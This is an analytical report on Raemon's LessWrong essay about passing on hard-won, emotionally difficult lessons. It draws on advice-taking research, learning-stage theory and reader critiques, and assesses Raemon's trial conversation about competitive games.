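# Raemon's "Subskills of Listening to Wisdom": learning hard lessons without reliving them

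## Why warnings from experience fail to get through

People who have learned something painfully often try to spare others the same pain, but often fail. An older colleague gives a warning, and a younger one agrees with it but makes the mistake anyway. In *Subskills of "Listening to Wisdom"*, Raemon (2024) tries to explain why and to find a way around it. Raemon is the pen name of Raymond Arnold, who works on the team behind LessWrong, the web forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence where he published the essay on 9 December 2024. He proposes that a lesson might pass without the pain if the person who has it (the "giver") and the person who needs it (the "receiver") have about 15 skills between them.

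### Three warnings and what the listeners heard

Raemon opens with three short scenes. In one, an adviser tells a graduate student to slow down or burn out. The student takes this to mean that overwork will lead to about a week of tiredness. The work is exciting, and the student may also have absorbed authority figures' demands for constant full effort, so the student keeps the same pace and burns out.

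In one scene in the essay, a young founder of a company or charity announces a plan to solve some problem, X. The adviser replies that many talented people have tried X and found it intractable, and that a newcomer needs either a different angle or a specific reason to expect this attempt to work. The founder takes this to mean that the others did not try very hard. The adviser then names particular obstacles. The founder now hears that the plan is basically right but needs some extra thought about those obstacles, and privately suspects that the adviser doesn't understand the field. A year later the founder publishes a post saying that they tried X and it was hard, and the next person to try X learns almost nothing from it. Raemon had overheard one too many of these founders about four years before he wrote the essay, and had been asking himself ever since how to avoid being one.

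The last scene is a workshop where people work on puzzles from *Thinking Physics*, Lewis Carroll Epstein's book of conceptual problems. A participant objects that they don't know enough physics, and the instructor explains that the point is to reason from first principles. After an hour, the participant reaches a wrong answer. The instructor asks how they could have got there faster, and they say the puzzle was impossible. The instructor points out that the physicists who first solved such problems lacked the knowledge too, and that clever non-physicists often manage these puzzles in a few hours. The participant hears a demand to do something exhausting that will not work, and spends their remaining effort arguing that nobody in their position could have solved it. Raemon admits that the instructor probably explained the mental moves badly.

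That admission deserves more room than a parenthesis. All three scenes are told from the side of the person giving the warning, so what each listener "heard" is a guess by that person, who could easily mistake a bad explanation for a bad listener. The founder's scene is also told with hindsight. Founders who dismissed the same warning and then succeeded don't write the post-mortems that Raemon had been reading. Other people's failures are evidence about a plan, sometimes strong evidence, but it can be reasonable for a founder to give them less than full weight.

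### Fear and size

Warnings from experience fail to get through partly because much expertise is *tacit knowledge*, which is hard to put into words and which people usually pick up by practice or by watching someone who has it. Raemon notes that video has made some of it far easier to share, and that armed forces teach some of it through simulation exercises in which trainees have to discover the pieces for themselves. He focuses on a narrower kind, which he calls "tacit soulful knowledge" and which a person can acquire only by changing a belief they depend on emotionally or by drastically changing a deep belief.

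A belief is *load-bearing* when someone's self-image, motivation or peace of mind depends on it, so that giving it up is frightening. The workshop participant may have such a belief. Raemon suspects that many people think a good person tries hard at difficult things but has no obligation to attempt impossible ones. For someone who lives by that rule, admitting that the puzzle is merely difficult means either hours of draining work or a lower opinion of themselves, and arguments about physics don't change that choice. Raemon has had a similar reaction himself. He once put off some paperwork for two days, though it only required six tick marks, and he was furious when he realized he could plan a way through it, because then he would have to do it.

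Other lessons fail to get through because they require such a large change in belief. The founder already knows, vaguely, that there will be things to learn, but does not expect to work hard for a year and learn nothing new, or to have to stop carrying out the plan right now and gather information. So they agree with the warning and leave the plan nearly as it was. Raemon describes listeners repeatedly feeling that they have got the point well before they have, and finding it tiring to go further. The two obstacles often occur together, since much else usually depends on a belief that needs a huge revision.

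Listeners also interpret what they hear through a *frame*, a set of assumptions and categories. If the founder assumes that projects fail for lack of effort, "many people have failed at this" will sound like "many people were half-hearted", even when someone repeats it more loudly.

Two years earlier, in *Sazen* (2022), Duncan Sabien had described a related failure without the emotional part. He coined "sazen" for a word or phrase that summarises an idea accurately but is not enough to convey it to someone who lacks it, or to distinguish it from similar ideas. His first example is the sentence "Duncan Sabien is a teacher and a writer". People who know him well recognise it as accurate, but strangers picture a typical teacher and a typical writer, and he is neither. Another example is the single page of notes that a biochemistry student may take into a test. It reminds the student who wrote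 it of half a term's work, but would have taught that student almost nothing on the first day.

The trouble with a sazen is that it seems complete when it isn't. A proverb makes sense on first hearing, but Sabien thinks its deeper meaning usually arrives years later, in the middle of the kind of situation it was about. He compares proverbs to a vaccine that rarely prevents the first illness but helps a person recognise and fight off later ones. In *Sazen*, a collection of such insights on LessWrong, hath (2024) likewise says they won't stop the reader's first mistake.

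"Pace yourself, or you'll burn out" is a sazen by this definition, and the idea explains the graduate student's case fairly well. It explains less about the workshop participant, who fought the lesson even with the puzzle in front of them and the instructor beside them. Sabien and Raemon also disagree about what the listener should do. Sabien advises storing the saying away and carrying on, which does little harm when the first mistake is minor, but Raemon wants to avoid the first burnout. Sabien allows that this may be possible, since he doubts that any experience is truly beyond words, but he insists that putting it into words takes work. He reports that his partner, Logan Strohl, needed 14,000 words to get an eight-word sentence from certainly misleading to probably still misleading.

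### What the burnout warning leaves out

A 20-year-old reader who identified with the founder commented under the essay that burnout is not real, meaning that people use the label for something more complicated than they understand. The reader thought this made people's advice about burnout unhelpful. In the reader's view, someone who doesn't know a listener's circumstances, or even what the listener wants, can seldom give good advice, and the best advice the reader had received was aimed at nobody in particular. They also asked Raemon to correct their belief about burnout if it was false.

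Raemon answered that people mean several things by burnout and that each of them is real. He described three.

Overwork burnout comes after months of 60-hour weeks. The mind goes foggy, and the body starts to rebel at the thought of more of the same. For Raemon it lasts one to three weeks if he notices it and switches to a more relaxed routine. He knows it well enough to plan to work up to his limit on a big project and then take a couple of weeks to recover.

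In trapped burnout, the person is just as overworked but can't stop, because other people or their own future depend on the work, and things they care about would collapse if they took a break. Raemon describes a sick, coerced feeling quite unlike tiredness. Sometimes a boss demands the work, and leaving would cost the person money they need. Sometimes the person volunteered, and quitting would mean changing how they see themselves and how others see them.

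Conflict burnout can happen without long hours. A person is in a dispute at work or in a close relationship and can't discuss parts of it with anyone. The people they can talk to see it in a way that feels wrong, until the person finds it hard to trust their own judgement. Leaving is often the right choice, but it is often difficult because the person needs the money or has built an identity around the group. Raemon has not quite been through this himself, but people he knows who have, or who stopped believing in their job or mission, struggled for months to do much of anything deliberately.

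Given this list, the graduate student's mistake is understandable. "Tired and unproductive for a week" is close to the low end of what Raemon reports for overwork burnout. But the word "burnout" also covers months of incapacity, and the adviser never said which meaning was intended. The advice to pace oneself also doesn't fit every kind of burnout. It suits an overworked student who is free to slow down, does little for one who can't, and may be beside the point for one who is in a bitter conflict with a supervisor. A student could take the warning seriously, keep sensible hours, and still lose half a year.

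So the young founder was partly right. In his reply, Raemon concedes that the word covers different things, but he does not support the claim that it refers to nothing real. He had also partly accepted the complaint about advisers in the essay, where he asks the person giving advice to find out what will work for the particular listener.

People who warn about burnout also disagree about what it is. The World Health Organization, in the edition of its disease classification that took effect in 2022, defines burnout as the result of chronic workplace stress that has not been managed successfully. It restricts the term to work, which excludes exhaustion from a failing relationship, but Raemon counts such exhaustion among the worst cases of burnout. A listener who asks two well-informed advisers what to avoid may therefore get two different answers, and some scepticism about either is reasonable.

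### How far people discount advice

Psychologists have measured how much people move when someone tells them something different from what they believe. In the usual experiment a participant estimates a number, sees another person's estimate, and then gives a final one. The *weight of advice* is the share of the gap that the participant closes:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

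A score of 0 means the participant ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. Suppose a student expects to lose 1 week to burnout, an adviser says 20, and the student settles on 5. The student's score is (5 − 1) / (20 − 1), or about 0.21. Averaging the two estimates would have given 10.5 weeks.

In *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (2000), Ilan Yaniv and Eli Kleinberger measured this weighting in three studies and what people would pay for advice in a fourth. Participants gave other people's opinions less weight than their own. Yaniv and Kleinberger explain this without appealing to fear or pride, suggesting that people can inspect their own reasons for an opinion but not the adviser's. A good reputation was also easier for advisers to lose than to gain.

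In a follow-up study, *Receiving Other People's Advice*, Yaniv (2004) asked 30 students for the dates of 15 historical events, such as the opening of the Suez Canal, then showed them another student's answer to each question and let them revise their own. Accurate final answers earned a small bonus. The average weight of advice was 0.27, and 28 of the 30 students averaged below one half, although their advisers were overall about as accurate as the students themselves. At that weight, the imaginary student above would end up at about six weeks. Even this limited listening cut the average error from 56 years to 45.

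Yaniv's next experiment, with 48 participants, bears on Raemon's point about size. The more knowledgeable half gave a weight of 0.33 to advice close to their own estimate, but only 0.17 to advice far from it. The less knowledgeable half showed no such decline. *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* reports later experiments that complicate this pattern, because people also gave little weight to advice very close to their own estimate and tended to keep the figure they had. Still, a warning that calls for a very large change seems less likely to be heeded for that reason alone, at least by listeners who know something about the subject, as founders usually do.

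The 2004 figure is on the low side. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets from 17,296 participants and found an average weight of 0.39, with signs that including unpublished studies would lower it. What participants knew about the adviser mattered most. They gave a weight of about 0.48 to advisers who showed signs of expertise and 0.32 to those who seemed to be poor advisers. Age made no detectable difference among adults, which counts against the old complaint, repeated at the start of Raemon's essay, that the young won't listen. However, very few of the studies included teenagers or people over 65.

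An average of 0.39 can include people who keep their first answer as well as people who move partway towards the advice. Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, in *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, analysed more than 100,000 individual judgements from 49 studies and separated people who kept their first answer, people who adopted the advice and people who landed in between. Compromise was the most common response overall and full adoption was fairly rare, but in some studies more people kept their first answer than compromised. The founder who adds a little thinking about the obstacles is compromising, while the workshop participant is refusing to move at all.

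All this makes it likely that the graduate student would have discounted the warning even with nothing emotional at stake, but it doesn't show how much fear adds. Yaniv points out that his participants typed their answers in private, didn't have to justify them and had no need to save face. The questions, such as the date of the Suez Canal, also had little bearing on anyone's self-respect. When a participant moves away from the advice, researchers usually record a zero, as Bailey and colleagues note, so a founder who came out of the conversation surer of the plan than before would count as someone who merely ignored the advice. The experiments also record only what people answer, while Raemon's complaint is about what they do afterwards. A student could write down "20 weeks", score a full 1.0, and go on working the same hours.

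## How to pass on a hard lesson and how to take one in

*Subskills of "Listening to Wisdom"* lists seven skills for the giver and eight for the receiver, in no particular order. This report arranges them below in the order two people would probably first need them in a conversation.

| Step | Giver's skills | Receiver's skills |
|---|---|---|
| Decide to listen closely | Conveying that the lesson matters | Caring whether a belief needs to change |
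| Say what the lesson changes | Introspection; spotting the moments when the lesson made a difference | |
| Find out where the receiver stands | Understanding the other person | Knowing which of one's own beliefs are load-bearing |
| Tell the experience as a story | Storytelling; clear teaching | |
| Question the giver | | Interviewing; persistent effort |
| Imagine the experience and let go | Keeping the conversation emotionally safe | Imagination; grieving; emotional stability |
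| Check before accepting | | Knowing when one isn't ready |

Strength on one side can probably make up for weakness on the other, though Raemon suspects that some minimum level of each skill is needed. He also admits that he emphasizes stories because of how his own mind works. Some people he knows think in mathematics instead and seem to do much the same thing.

The lesson Raemon plans out most fully is that problems that feel impossible can sometimes be solved, which the physics workshop participant refused to believe. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who founded LessWrong, had written about it years earlier in *Shut up and do the impossible*, where he recalls complaining in his youth that a precise theory of intelligence was impossible. Raemon uses "impossible" for much easier problems too, and said in a later discussion that it starts at an unfair class assignment.

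### Deciding to listen closely

Nobody can listen deeply all day, so Raemon suggests trying it when the other person keeps repeating a point in an agitated way, or when you notice yourself doing so. The person repeating the point may have been ignored, but they may also be upset about something else or be the one who isn't listening. Raemon suggests checking whether either of you is missing anything and, if that isn't obvious, asking the person what they think the other hasn't taken in. He had tried this question two or three times, and it seemed to work.

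A reader, romeostevensit, commented on the essay that a speaker's agitation can come from fear that the other person will never understand. A speaker with this fear tends to insist harder, which Raemon thinks usually backfires because people mirror each other. Someone who wants to be heard often does better by listening first.

Both cues are present in the physics workshop, where the participant and the instructor each keep repeating themselves. Raemon imagines taking the participant aside and saying, gently or like a tough coach, that there is something they aren't trying to hear, and that now may not be the right time for it. The giver has to convey through tone of voice and eye contact that the lesson matters, which only works if there is already some trust. A confident crank could do all this just as well. The receiver has to care whether an important belief of theirs needs to change,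 and if they don't, it is hard to see how the giver could make up for that.

### Saying what the lesson changes

Before explaining anything, the person passing on a hard lesson works out what someone who has absorbed it does differently from someone who merely agrees with it. This takes introspection and the ability to identify particular moments when the lesson changed what they themselves thought or did next.

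Raemon describes behaviour an instructor could look for to tell whether someone has learned to handle problems that feel impossible. People who have learned this spend little effort rehearsing why the problem can't be solved. When they catch themselves doing so, they may rephrase the thought as "I don't currently see how to do this". They reliably find strategies that give them some traction, and these work at least some of the time. For instance, they may list what makes the problem difficult and look for a way around each item. The feeling of impossibility doesn't demoralise them or slow their thinking.

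Someone could show all of this and still foolishly spend months on a problem without making progress. So Raemon adds that a wise person knows their limits, takes breaks and sometimes gives up. He says he can't yet explain how to tell "I should leave this for a while" from "this is stupid and I should stop", except that the two feel slightly different.

Raemon worries that a student will take in only the demand and end up with an inner critic, with Raemon's face, that glares at them to do the impossible and offers no help. To prevent this, the teacher has to pass on some tactics along with the belief. Raemon's example is to think of at least ten approaches, including at least two never tried before, and to take a break of days or weeks if the work still feels like pointless grinding 30 minutes later. He offers the numbers only as an illustration. The rule for stopping is probably more important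 than the ten approaches, because a student who remembers only the approaches could exhaust themselves.

### Finding out where the receiver stands

To adapt the lesson to the receiver, the giver needs some idea of how that person thinks, but the essay says little about how to get one. In a later review, Hugo L, a LessWrong reader studying for a master's degree in education, tried to fill this gap. Hugo L rated the essay the most useful in daily life of the 2024 LessWrong posts they had read, but couldn't fully apply it until they added a theory about stages of learning.

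The theory comes from Gerald Grow's *Teaching Learners to be Self-Directed* (1991). Grow taught magazine journalism, and he began to rethink his methods when a student came to hate him, no matter how nice he was to her or how much interest he took in how she learned. He concluded that students differ in how far they can direct their own learning, and he described four stages. Dependent learners need an authority to tell them what to do and how. Interested learners respond to enthusiasm and reasons. Involved learners can explore a subject alongside a good guide. Self-directed learners set their own goals and use experts as they see fit. A person can be at different stages in different subjects, such as self-directed in law and dependent in physics.

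Hugo L thinks that the people who ignore hard-won advice are mostly in the middle two stages of learning, between dependent and self-directed. Dependent learners know too little to draw their own conclusions, and self-directed learners have usually had enough real-world experience already. The adviser should therefore ask open questions to find out which stage the person is in, and then adapt to it. If an interested learner has a grand plan, the adviser should ask them to find out whether anyone has tried it before and, if they can't see why it failed, help them work it out.

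This suits the founder better than the workshop participant. The participant is a dependent learner in physics, and the instructor has given them an exercise meant for a self-directed one. Grow warns that such students may resent the teacher for forcing freedom on them before they are ready, which is more or less what happens in Raemon's scene. So dependent learners can reject a lesson too, and the reason may have little to do with a load-bearing belief. The participant may have needed more direction at the start. Grow also describes a "false independent" student, who insists on doing things their own way while avoiding the details of the subject. This describes the founder fairly well. Grow suggests giving such students a strong-willed teacher who challenges them to be effective as well as autonomous.

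Grow calls his theory "a model, not a law". Three years later, in *In Defense of the Staged Self-Directed Learning Model* (1994), he accepted a critic's point that a mismatch between teacher and student can sometimes work better than a match. In the version on his website, he also admitted that a student's stage may be harder to observe than it first appeared. So putting people in situations they may not be ready for isn't always a mistake, but an instructor who does it should have some reason to think these particular people can cope.

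The receiver can save the giver much of this guesswork by knowing which of their own beliefs the others depend on. If they can say "if this is possible, then I have to do it, and I can't face that", Raemon can answer that they may admit something is possible and worth doing, and still not do it. He argues that a moral rule that forces people to deceive themselves about what is possible is bad by its own standards, and that someone who sees the truth and chooses not to act is better off than someone who hides from it. He thinks this answer would have worked on his younger self, but not necessarily on anyone else.

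### Telling the experience as a story

Raemon is optimistic that people can learn hard lessons without reliving them because novels already seem to make this possible. People who live through a dictatorship learn how much it matters to prevent one, but by then it may be too late, since dictatorships are hard to get out of. Readers of Orwell's *1984* get some of the same understanding without living through one. Their understanding is probably shallower, but Raemon points out that it can also be clearer, because people who live under a propaganda ministry may find it hard to see what is happening to them.

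This is weaker proof than it sounds. The novel makes readers feel that tyranny is terrible, but Raemon's test is whether people act differently, and nobody can tell from a reader's horror what that reader would do if their country began sliding into tyranny. Most readers also can't check the story, and Orwell himself had never lived in a state like the one he invented.

Raemon knows from experience that stories can mislead. From *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's fan novel, he learned that people are allowed to aim at something as large as ending death. But he also came away vaguely believing that training in rationality would give people something like superpowers, although the book includes a warning that hard problems may take decades. A series of novels, *The Steerswoman*, later gave him a more modest view, in which clear thinking helps a little in confusing situations.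 He estimates that a simple trick sometimes returns 300% on the effort, but that steady work returns more like 10–20% a year once the time spent looking for tricks is counted. If he could keep the effect of only one of these works, he would still choose that of the Harry Potter novel. He may be right about what it did for him, but a reader choosing between the two stories needs evidence from outside both.

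A story from the giver's own life is easier to question, and it can be a small one. At one workshop, a participant said they couldn't have solved a puzzle because they didn't know a certain concept. Raemon replied that he hadn't understood the concept either when he did the exercise. He had spent an hour on two or three ideas for inventing it himself, then got the answer wrong for an unrelated reason. The participant seemed to find this helpful, perhaps partly because the story wasn't a triumph. The story also showed the steps he took using only what he had known at the start. Explaining those steps takes clear teaching. Another LessWrong user later told him that listeners need examples like this, which the speaker has lived through and can explain, because "impossible problems can be defeated" is false as stated and sounds like boasting.

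Even a good story may not convey the whole lesson. Raemon has said that *Shut up and do the impossible* and another of Yudkowsky's pieces motivated him to build a training programme, but that he was still missing something until he himself solved a fairly minor problem that had seemed impossible.

### Asking what a confident beginner would miss

If the giver is bad at explaining, the receiver can make up for it by interviewing well. Raemon suggests that the receiver sum up the lesson as best they can, then ask how someone who gave that summary, and was sure they had understood, might still go wrong. Suppose the workshop participant says, "So I should keep coming up with approaches until one works." The instructor can now tell that the participant missed the part about stopping, which they couldn't have told from a nod.

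The receiver should expect to do this several times before trusting the feeling of having understood the point, which is why persistence is on the list. Paraphrasing and real curiosity about what the other person is thinking both help.

Trainers and researchers have a more developed method for the same job, *cognitive task analysis*, a family of techniques for drawing out experts' tacit knowledge. One of these is the critical decision method, which the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues developed in the 1980s. The interviewer asks the expert to describe a difficult incident they handled personally, such as a fire, and establishes the order of events. The interviewer then goes back over the incident, asking what the expert noticed at each point, what else they considered doing and what a less experienced person might have got wrong.

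That last question is close to Raemon's. His version has the advantage of testing the receiver's understanding as well as the expert's memory. But it starts from a summary, and experts asked about a summary tend to answer with general rules. A receiver would probably do better to ask about a specific incident first ("when did you last nearly give up on something and turn out to be wrong?") and save Raemon's question for the end. Cognitive task analysis won't help much with fear, though, because it is a method for finding out what experts know, and a reluctant student still has to be persuaded to believe it.

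### Imagining the experience and letting go

Someone who learns the lesson the ordinary way meets a problem that feels so impossible that they can't keep their thoughts on it. They try anyway, succeed, and realise that the feeling wasn't a reliable guide. Raemon asks the receiver to imagine the whole experience, including the blank impossibility, being unable to see past the feeling, and then getting through. For this they need an *experience library*, a set of memories similar enough to the unfamiliar experience that they can use them to imagine it. A receiver who finds the giver's story flat can gather the facts by interview, write their own version, and ask the giver whether it is right.

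For this lesson, the exercise provides no evidence that the feeling of impossibility is unreliable, because an imagined problem is solved whenever the person imagining it decides that it is. The exercise may make the idea vivid and make someone more willing to try, but a sceptical participant could reasonably remain sceptical.

To avoid this difficulty, the reader ryan_b proposed that when participants start insisting a puzzle was impossible, the instructor should make "why is it impossible?" the exercise for the rest of the session. ryan_b predicted that at least some of them would make partial progress. ryan_b had once dropped an idea almost at once over an obstacle that seemed insurmountable, without knowing the relevant physics, but soon began to wonder why exactly it was insurmountable. For every obstacle since, ryan_b had eventually found at least a new path to try, though the idea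 wasn't working yet. Raemon replied that he was already trying to teach this skill. The proposal also redirects the effort participants were putting into excuses, and lets them have a small real experience rather than imagine one.

The receiver may then have to give up the old belief, along with the pleasant idea of having already understood the lesson. Raemon calls this grieving. In *Deliberate Grieving*, he describes it as a skill he learned mostly during the pandemic and says it probably works differently for different people. In *Things I've Grieved*, he writes that he has thought he was finished grieving major losses and turned out to be wrong. One commenter prefers ruthlessness, which means deciding what one values most and dropping the rest without ceremony.

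For a large change of belief, Raemon wants the receiver to have lasting emotional stability, not just the ability to calm down. He also wants the giver to watch for signs that the receiver is getting hurt. A receiver who can handle such changes safely alone could do without this help, but Raemon recommends that both people know how to keep the receiver safe, so that each can notice what the other misses.

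For some lessons, a listener may need a better feel for numbers more than grief. If they hear "a week" when the speaker means "half a year", it might be enough to feel how different those are. Andrew Critch, who used to teach rationality workshops, suggests picturing a cube of ten by ten by ten blocks, which shows 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 at once. But he has tried many ways of teaching this and reports that even people who are good with numbers fail to connect them to their lives.

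### Checks before accepting a lesson

All of this makes people easier to persuade, which is only good if the lesson is sound. So the receiver should check the lesson before giving up the old belief.

*Sandboxing* means working out what the other person believes, and why, without yet adopting it. Raemon got the idea when a colleague told him that he seemed to load other people's beliefs straight into his mind, like a programmer running a stranger's code without reading it. Asking "what does Alice believe?" instead of "is this true?" lets the receiver build a complete picture of Alice's view and keep it separate from their own. If something about it feels wrong, they can stop for the day or for good. It may feel wrong because it is false, because it threatens a way of coping that they still need, or because they have taken in too much lately.

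The receiver can go further by *pre-grieving*, which means imagining that something they care about is false or lost, and what they would do then, so that they can think more clearly about whether it is. Yudkowsky recommended much the same in *Leave a Line of Retreat* (2008), arguing that picturing an unpleasant possibility takes less courage than judging how likely it is, and makes the judging easier afterwards. A commenter objected that picturing another reality isn't an argument for anything. That is correct, and the exercise shouldn't count as evidence either way. Raemon suggests pre-grieving several possibilities to avoid fixating on one. Fiction can also help. *Planning the Enemy's Retreat* argues that it lets people consider frightening ideas from a comfortable distance.

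A warning sometimes reflects the speaker's fear more than the danger. After Raemon had left the house unlocked a few times, a roommate told him that there had been burglaries in the neighbourhood, and a friend added that a break-in is frightening and feels like a violation, apart from the loss of property. He barely changed his mind, and thinks he probably should have changed it more. But he has also known people whose precautions against crime seemed closer to paranoia, and he finds it hard to tell the two apart from outside. He advises asking what the frightened person might know that is true and useful, even if they overreact to it. Here, crime figures are an easy way to check roughly how likely a burglary is, but the friend is a better source on what one is like.

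Groups can exploit the same openness. Raemon has known a few cults, and his warning signs are pressure to give up ties with outsiders, activities that leave members chronically short of sleep, a worldview that members must accept whole, requests that make members queasy, and a sense that questioning the leaders would go badly. Some of these groups tell one powerful story after another, some of them invented, so newcomers lose their old frames faster than they can judge the new ones. He doesn't think losing frames this quickly is sinister by itself, since it can also happen to someone who has just discovered a new worldview. He was uneasy when a younger person told him they were good at not being manipulated, because he had heard the same from people who later hurt themselves or others. He concedes that a cult might describe its methods much as he does, and that he plans to build an intense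 training community himself. He published the warnings partly so that other people would watch what he does.

Raemon is also cautious because someone whose essay he built on later died by suicide. He thinks that absorbing ideas which destroyed a load-bearing belief may have contributed, though he is not very confident of this. He gives a similar warning at the start of *Struggling like a Shadowmoth*, his essay on learning through hardship. He thinks such learning is necessary for some people and hazardous for others, and he doesn't know how to tell them apart in advance. The receiver may not know either, and most of these checks rely on the receiver's judgement just when someone is trying to change it. It would be sensible to discuss a large change of belief with a friend outside the conversation, and to distrust anyone who objects to that.

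## Does it work? Raemon's trial, his critics and the research

Raemon describes only one trial in detail in *Subskills of "Listening to Wisdom"*, and in it he was the one receiving the wisdom. After one of his workshops, a participant named George Wang told him he was probably missing something about *deliberate practice*, training with exercises and feedback already known to improve a skill. Raemon had practiced roughly this way with physics puzzles, a video game called Downwell and some programming. Wang thought Raemon should also take up a competitive game and reach at least an intermediate level.

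Raemon thought this sounded important, but he didn't want to do it. Such practice is exhausting, and he didn't expect to have many years before advanced AI arrived. He suggested they first spend an hour trying to pass the lesson on by talking, which seemed more promising to him than 40 to 120 hours of chess. If that failed, he could still play chess.

They ended up talking for two hours. For the conversation to be as good a use of each hour as the chess, it only had to teach him between a sixtieth and a twentieth as much, so it was reasonable to try it first. This comparison assumes that learning a fraction of a lesson gives the same fraction of its value. Raemon's own account of hard lessons suggests otherwise, since a founder who half-accepts a warning carries on much as before.

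### Two hours with George Wang

While Wang collected his thoughts, Raemon spent about 20 minutes planning how to teach people that seemingly impossible problems can be solved. He came to the conversation feeling very clever. Then he looked over his notes and realised that the method required him to listen, which he was in no state to do. He also noticed that he expected things to go reasonably well, although he had already concluded that a first attempt would half-work at best.

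Once they started, he kept asking Wang why each point was specific to competition. For example, he asked what he would be missing if he played chess against a computer in a world with no tournaments. Whenever one of them felt confused or misunderstood, they slowed down and looked for the distinction they had lost.

They concluded that competition shows people how wide the range of human skill is. Raemon had improved after about 40 hours of physics puzzles, but he had no idea how good he was, because nobody competes at them. Chess players have ratings, and Raemon found a figure of 605 million adult players, so someone who moves up by one percentage point overtakes about six million people. That player can also see how many people are still ahead and how much better the best programs are than any of them.

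They also agreed that old games such as chess are better for practice. Players and teachers have worked out which techniques to learn and in what order. Raemon had been inventing his exercises as he went, and many were inefficient. He suspects that training in such a game would teach him to spend more time looking for existing exercises and teachers.

Wang later added that chess programs may teach trust. A strong program can immediately show a player that a move was wrong and what would have been better, and the player has no reason to argue. After many such corrections, the player may learn what it is like to accept one completely, and may then do so more readily elsewhere. For Raemon's purposes this is the most interesting of the three ideas, since his founder accepts a correction only halfway. But accepting corrections completely is riskier outside chess, where few advisers are as reliable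 as a chess program.

At one point Raemon stopped listening again. He had brought up the feeling of competitiveness, which he already knew well. He had once gone go-karting with a colleague on a track that showed no lap times, and it had helped to judge his driving by whether he was keeping up. The topic excited him because it was a feeling that was hard to put into words. Then he noticed that Wang seemed less engaged, and realised that Wang had been trying to tell him something else.

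They finished without discussing what Raemon would do differently if he had fully absorbed all this. He guessed afterwards that he would plan with a more accurate idea of how long mastery takes, judge better how competent other people are likely to be, and hesitate less to change his mind completely when that was right. These guesses are sensible, but he wrote them without Wang, and a thoughtful person could have reached them without the conversation.

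Wang later added in the comments that games teach players to recognise which part of a situation will decide it. In the strategy game StarCraft, steering individual units well hardly matters if your opponent has a far stronger economy and army. Occasionally, though, an odd detail settles the match, and the player who notices it first may win. Wang doubted that people could easily practise this without clear rules and quick feedback. The skill seems at least as useful as anything on Raemon's list, but it was still missing from the list after two hours of questions.

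Raemon doesn't think he achieved a complete transfer, but he counts a few partial ones that felt new and valuable. Even that may overstate the result, because he had proposed to judge whether someone has absorbed a lesson by what they do differently, and the trial never got that far. He came away with explicit claims that anyone can write down. He tried meditating on the scale of human skill afterwards and reported that it hadn't really sunk in. The trial also involved little fear, because although he had once relied on his distaste for competitive play, he had largely come to terms with it before he talked to Wang.

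He also forecast, with a probability of more than 65%, that in a year he would still think the model was obviously useful in some way. He had practised estimating how often his insights hold up. Ideas that merely feel promising to him work out 10–30% of the time, but this one felt more like solving a physics puzzle, where he expects to be right about 75% of the time. Publishing a number is good practice, but this forecast is easy to fulfil because Raemon is the judge and any kind of usefulness counts, even one he hadn't yet imagined.

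### PoignardAzur's objections

A LessWrong reader, PoignardAzur, found the three opening scenes compelling but thought the rest of the essay didn't live up to them. In PoignardAzur's view, it had too many anecdotes for the amount of usable advice and didn't connect them into an explanation of why teaching fails.

Raemon answered that the anecdotes were the instructions. He said people usually gain wisdom through a long series of setbacks and achievements, and he was trying to convey his own in much less than the 14 years it had taken him. He had mainly meant to offer a blueprint, a complete list of the necessary skills, and he wanted readers to tell him if anything was missing. This explains the essay's shape. But if stories are how the lesson gets across, an attentive reader who got little from them is a small piece of evidence against the method. Raemon came close to explaining such readers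 away when he told PoignardAzur that doubt was reasonable, especially for someone far from having the prerequisite skills.

PoignardAzur also distrusted the number of skills. To them, a model with 15 parts looked like something people build when they aren't confident in any one part and want some redundancy. But if a transfer needs all 15 skills, a longer list makes success less likely. If each skill is present 90% of the time, independently of the others, all 15 will be present only about 21% of the time. PoignardAzur was still right to be suspicious, for a slightly different reason. Raemon allows strength in one skill to make up for weakness in another, above some minimum that he doesn't specify. After any failed conversation, someone can therefore find a skill that was too weak, so no failure counts as evidence against the list.

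One of the essay's admirers has used it in roughly this way. In an argument about whether suffering is inevitable, Hugo L told another commenter that they had dismissed the insights of many earlier thinkers, perhaps because they hadn't exercised the skill of "listening to wisdom", and linked to the essay. Hugo L may be right, but the commenter may also have listened and disagreed.

PoignardAzur criticized the trial most harshly, saying it seemed to have failed much more than it succeeded, yet hadn't changed Raemon's mind. Raemon had named chess as his fallback but, as far as PoignardAzur could tell, never played it. Raemon's guesses about what he would do differently angered PoignardAzur, who thought that someone who hasn't learned a lesson can't say what it would have been. PoignardAzur compared Raemon to an inventor trying to reach the moon with Aristotle's physics after a dozen others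 have failed. An onlooker may not be able to say what is wrong with the latest proposal, but can still expect it to fail unless the inventor has done useful work that the others hadn't.

The complaint about chess is valid, and Raemon's replies don't address it. Playing for 40 hours would have been a good check on the conversation, because he could then have listed what the conversation had missed. The guesses are easier to defend, because Raemon labelled them as guesses and his own method includes a way to test them. He could have sent Wang a summary of them and asked what was missing. The moon comparison gives outsiders a good reason to withhold belief, and Raemon accepted that it was reasonable to treat the idea as bogus until more evidence arrived. But it doesn't mean that nobody should try, and PoignardAzur agreed that uncertain ideas are worth posting.

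Raemon conceded most to his critics on falsification. PoignardAzur told him to distrust his own enthusiasm and look for ways to prove himself wrong. Raemon agreed that he hadn't been doing this and should, at least partly. He had been trying things, seeing how well they worked and reporting honestly. But he thinks most self-improvement is hard to test because its effects are slow and subtle. He also thinks randomised trials are too expensive to be worthwhile until a technique already seems to have a large effect. He knows developers of rationality training who published nothing until they were confident it worked, and believes their caution did more harm than good.

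He is probably right about randomised trials, but much simpler checks are possible. Before the conversation, Wang could have written down a few decisions that someone who had learned the lesson would make differently. Months later, a third person could have compared the list with what Raemon had done. One such comparison wouldn't prove much, but unlike the forecast, it could have counted against him.

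PoignardAzur's theory is that people learn by trying something and failing, so a teacher should give students a task they will fail at, then let them compare notes and try again, as PoignardAzur's software engineering school did. On this theory, conversation and vivid imagining may never reach the kinds of memory that this sort of knowledge needs. Raemon agreed that failure is an important part of learning.

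In Raemon's opening scenes, though, the workshop participant and the founder both fail and learn very little from it. Some lessons are also about avoiding a particular failure, such as burnout, and no school should let its students burn out for six months so that they can discuss it afterwards. PoignardAzur's approach works best when failures happen quickly, do little damage and are easy to interpret, as is often the case in programming.

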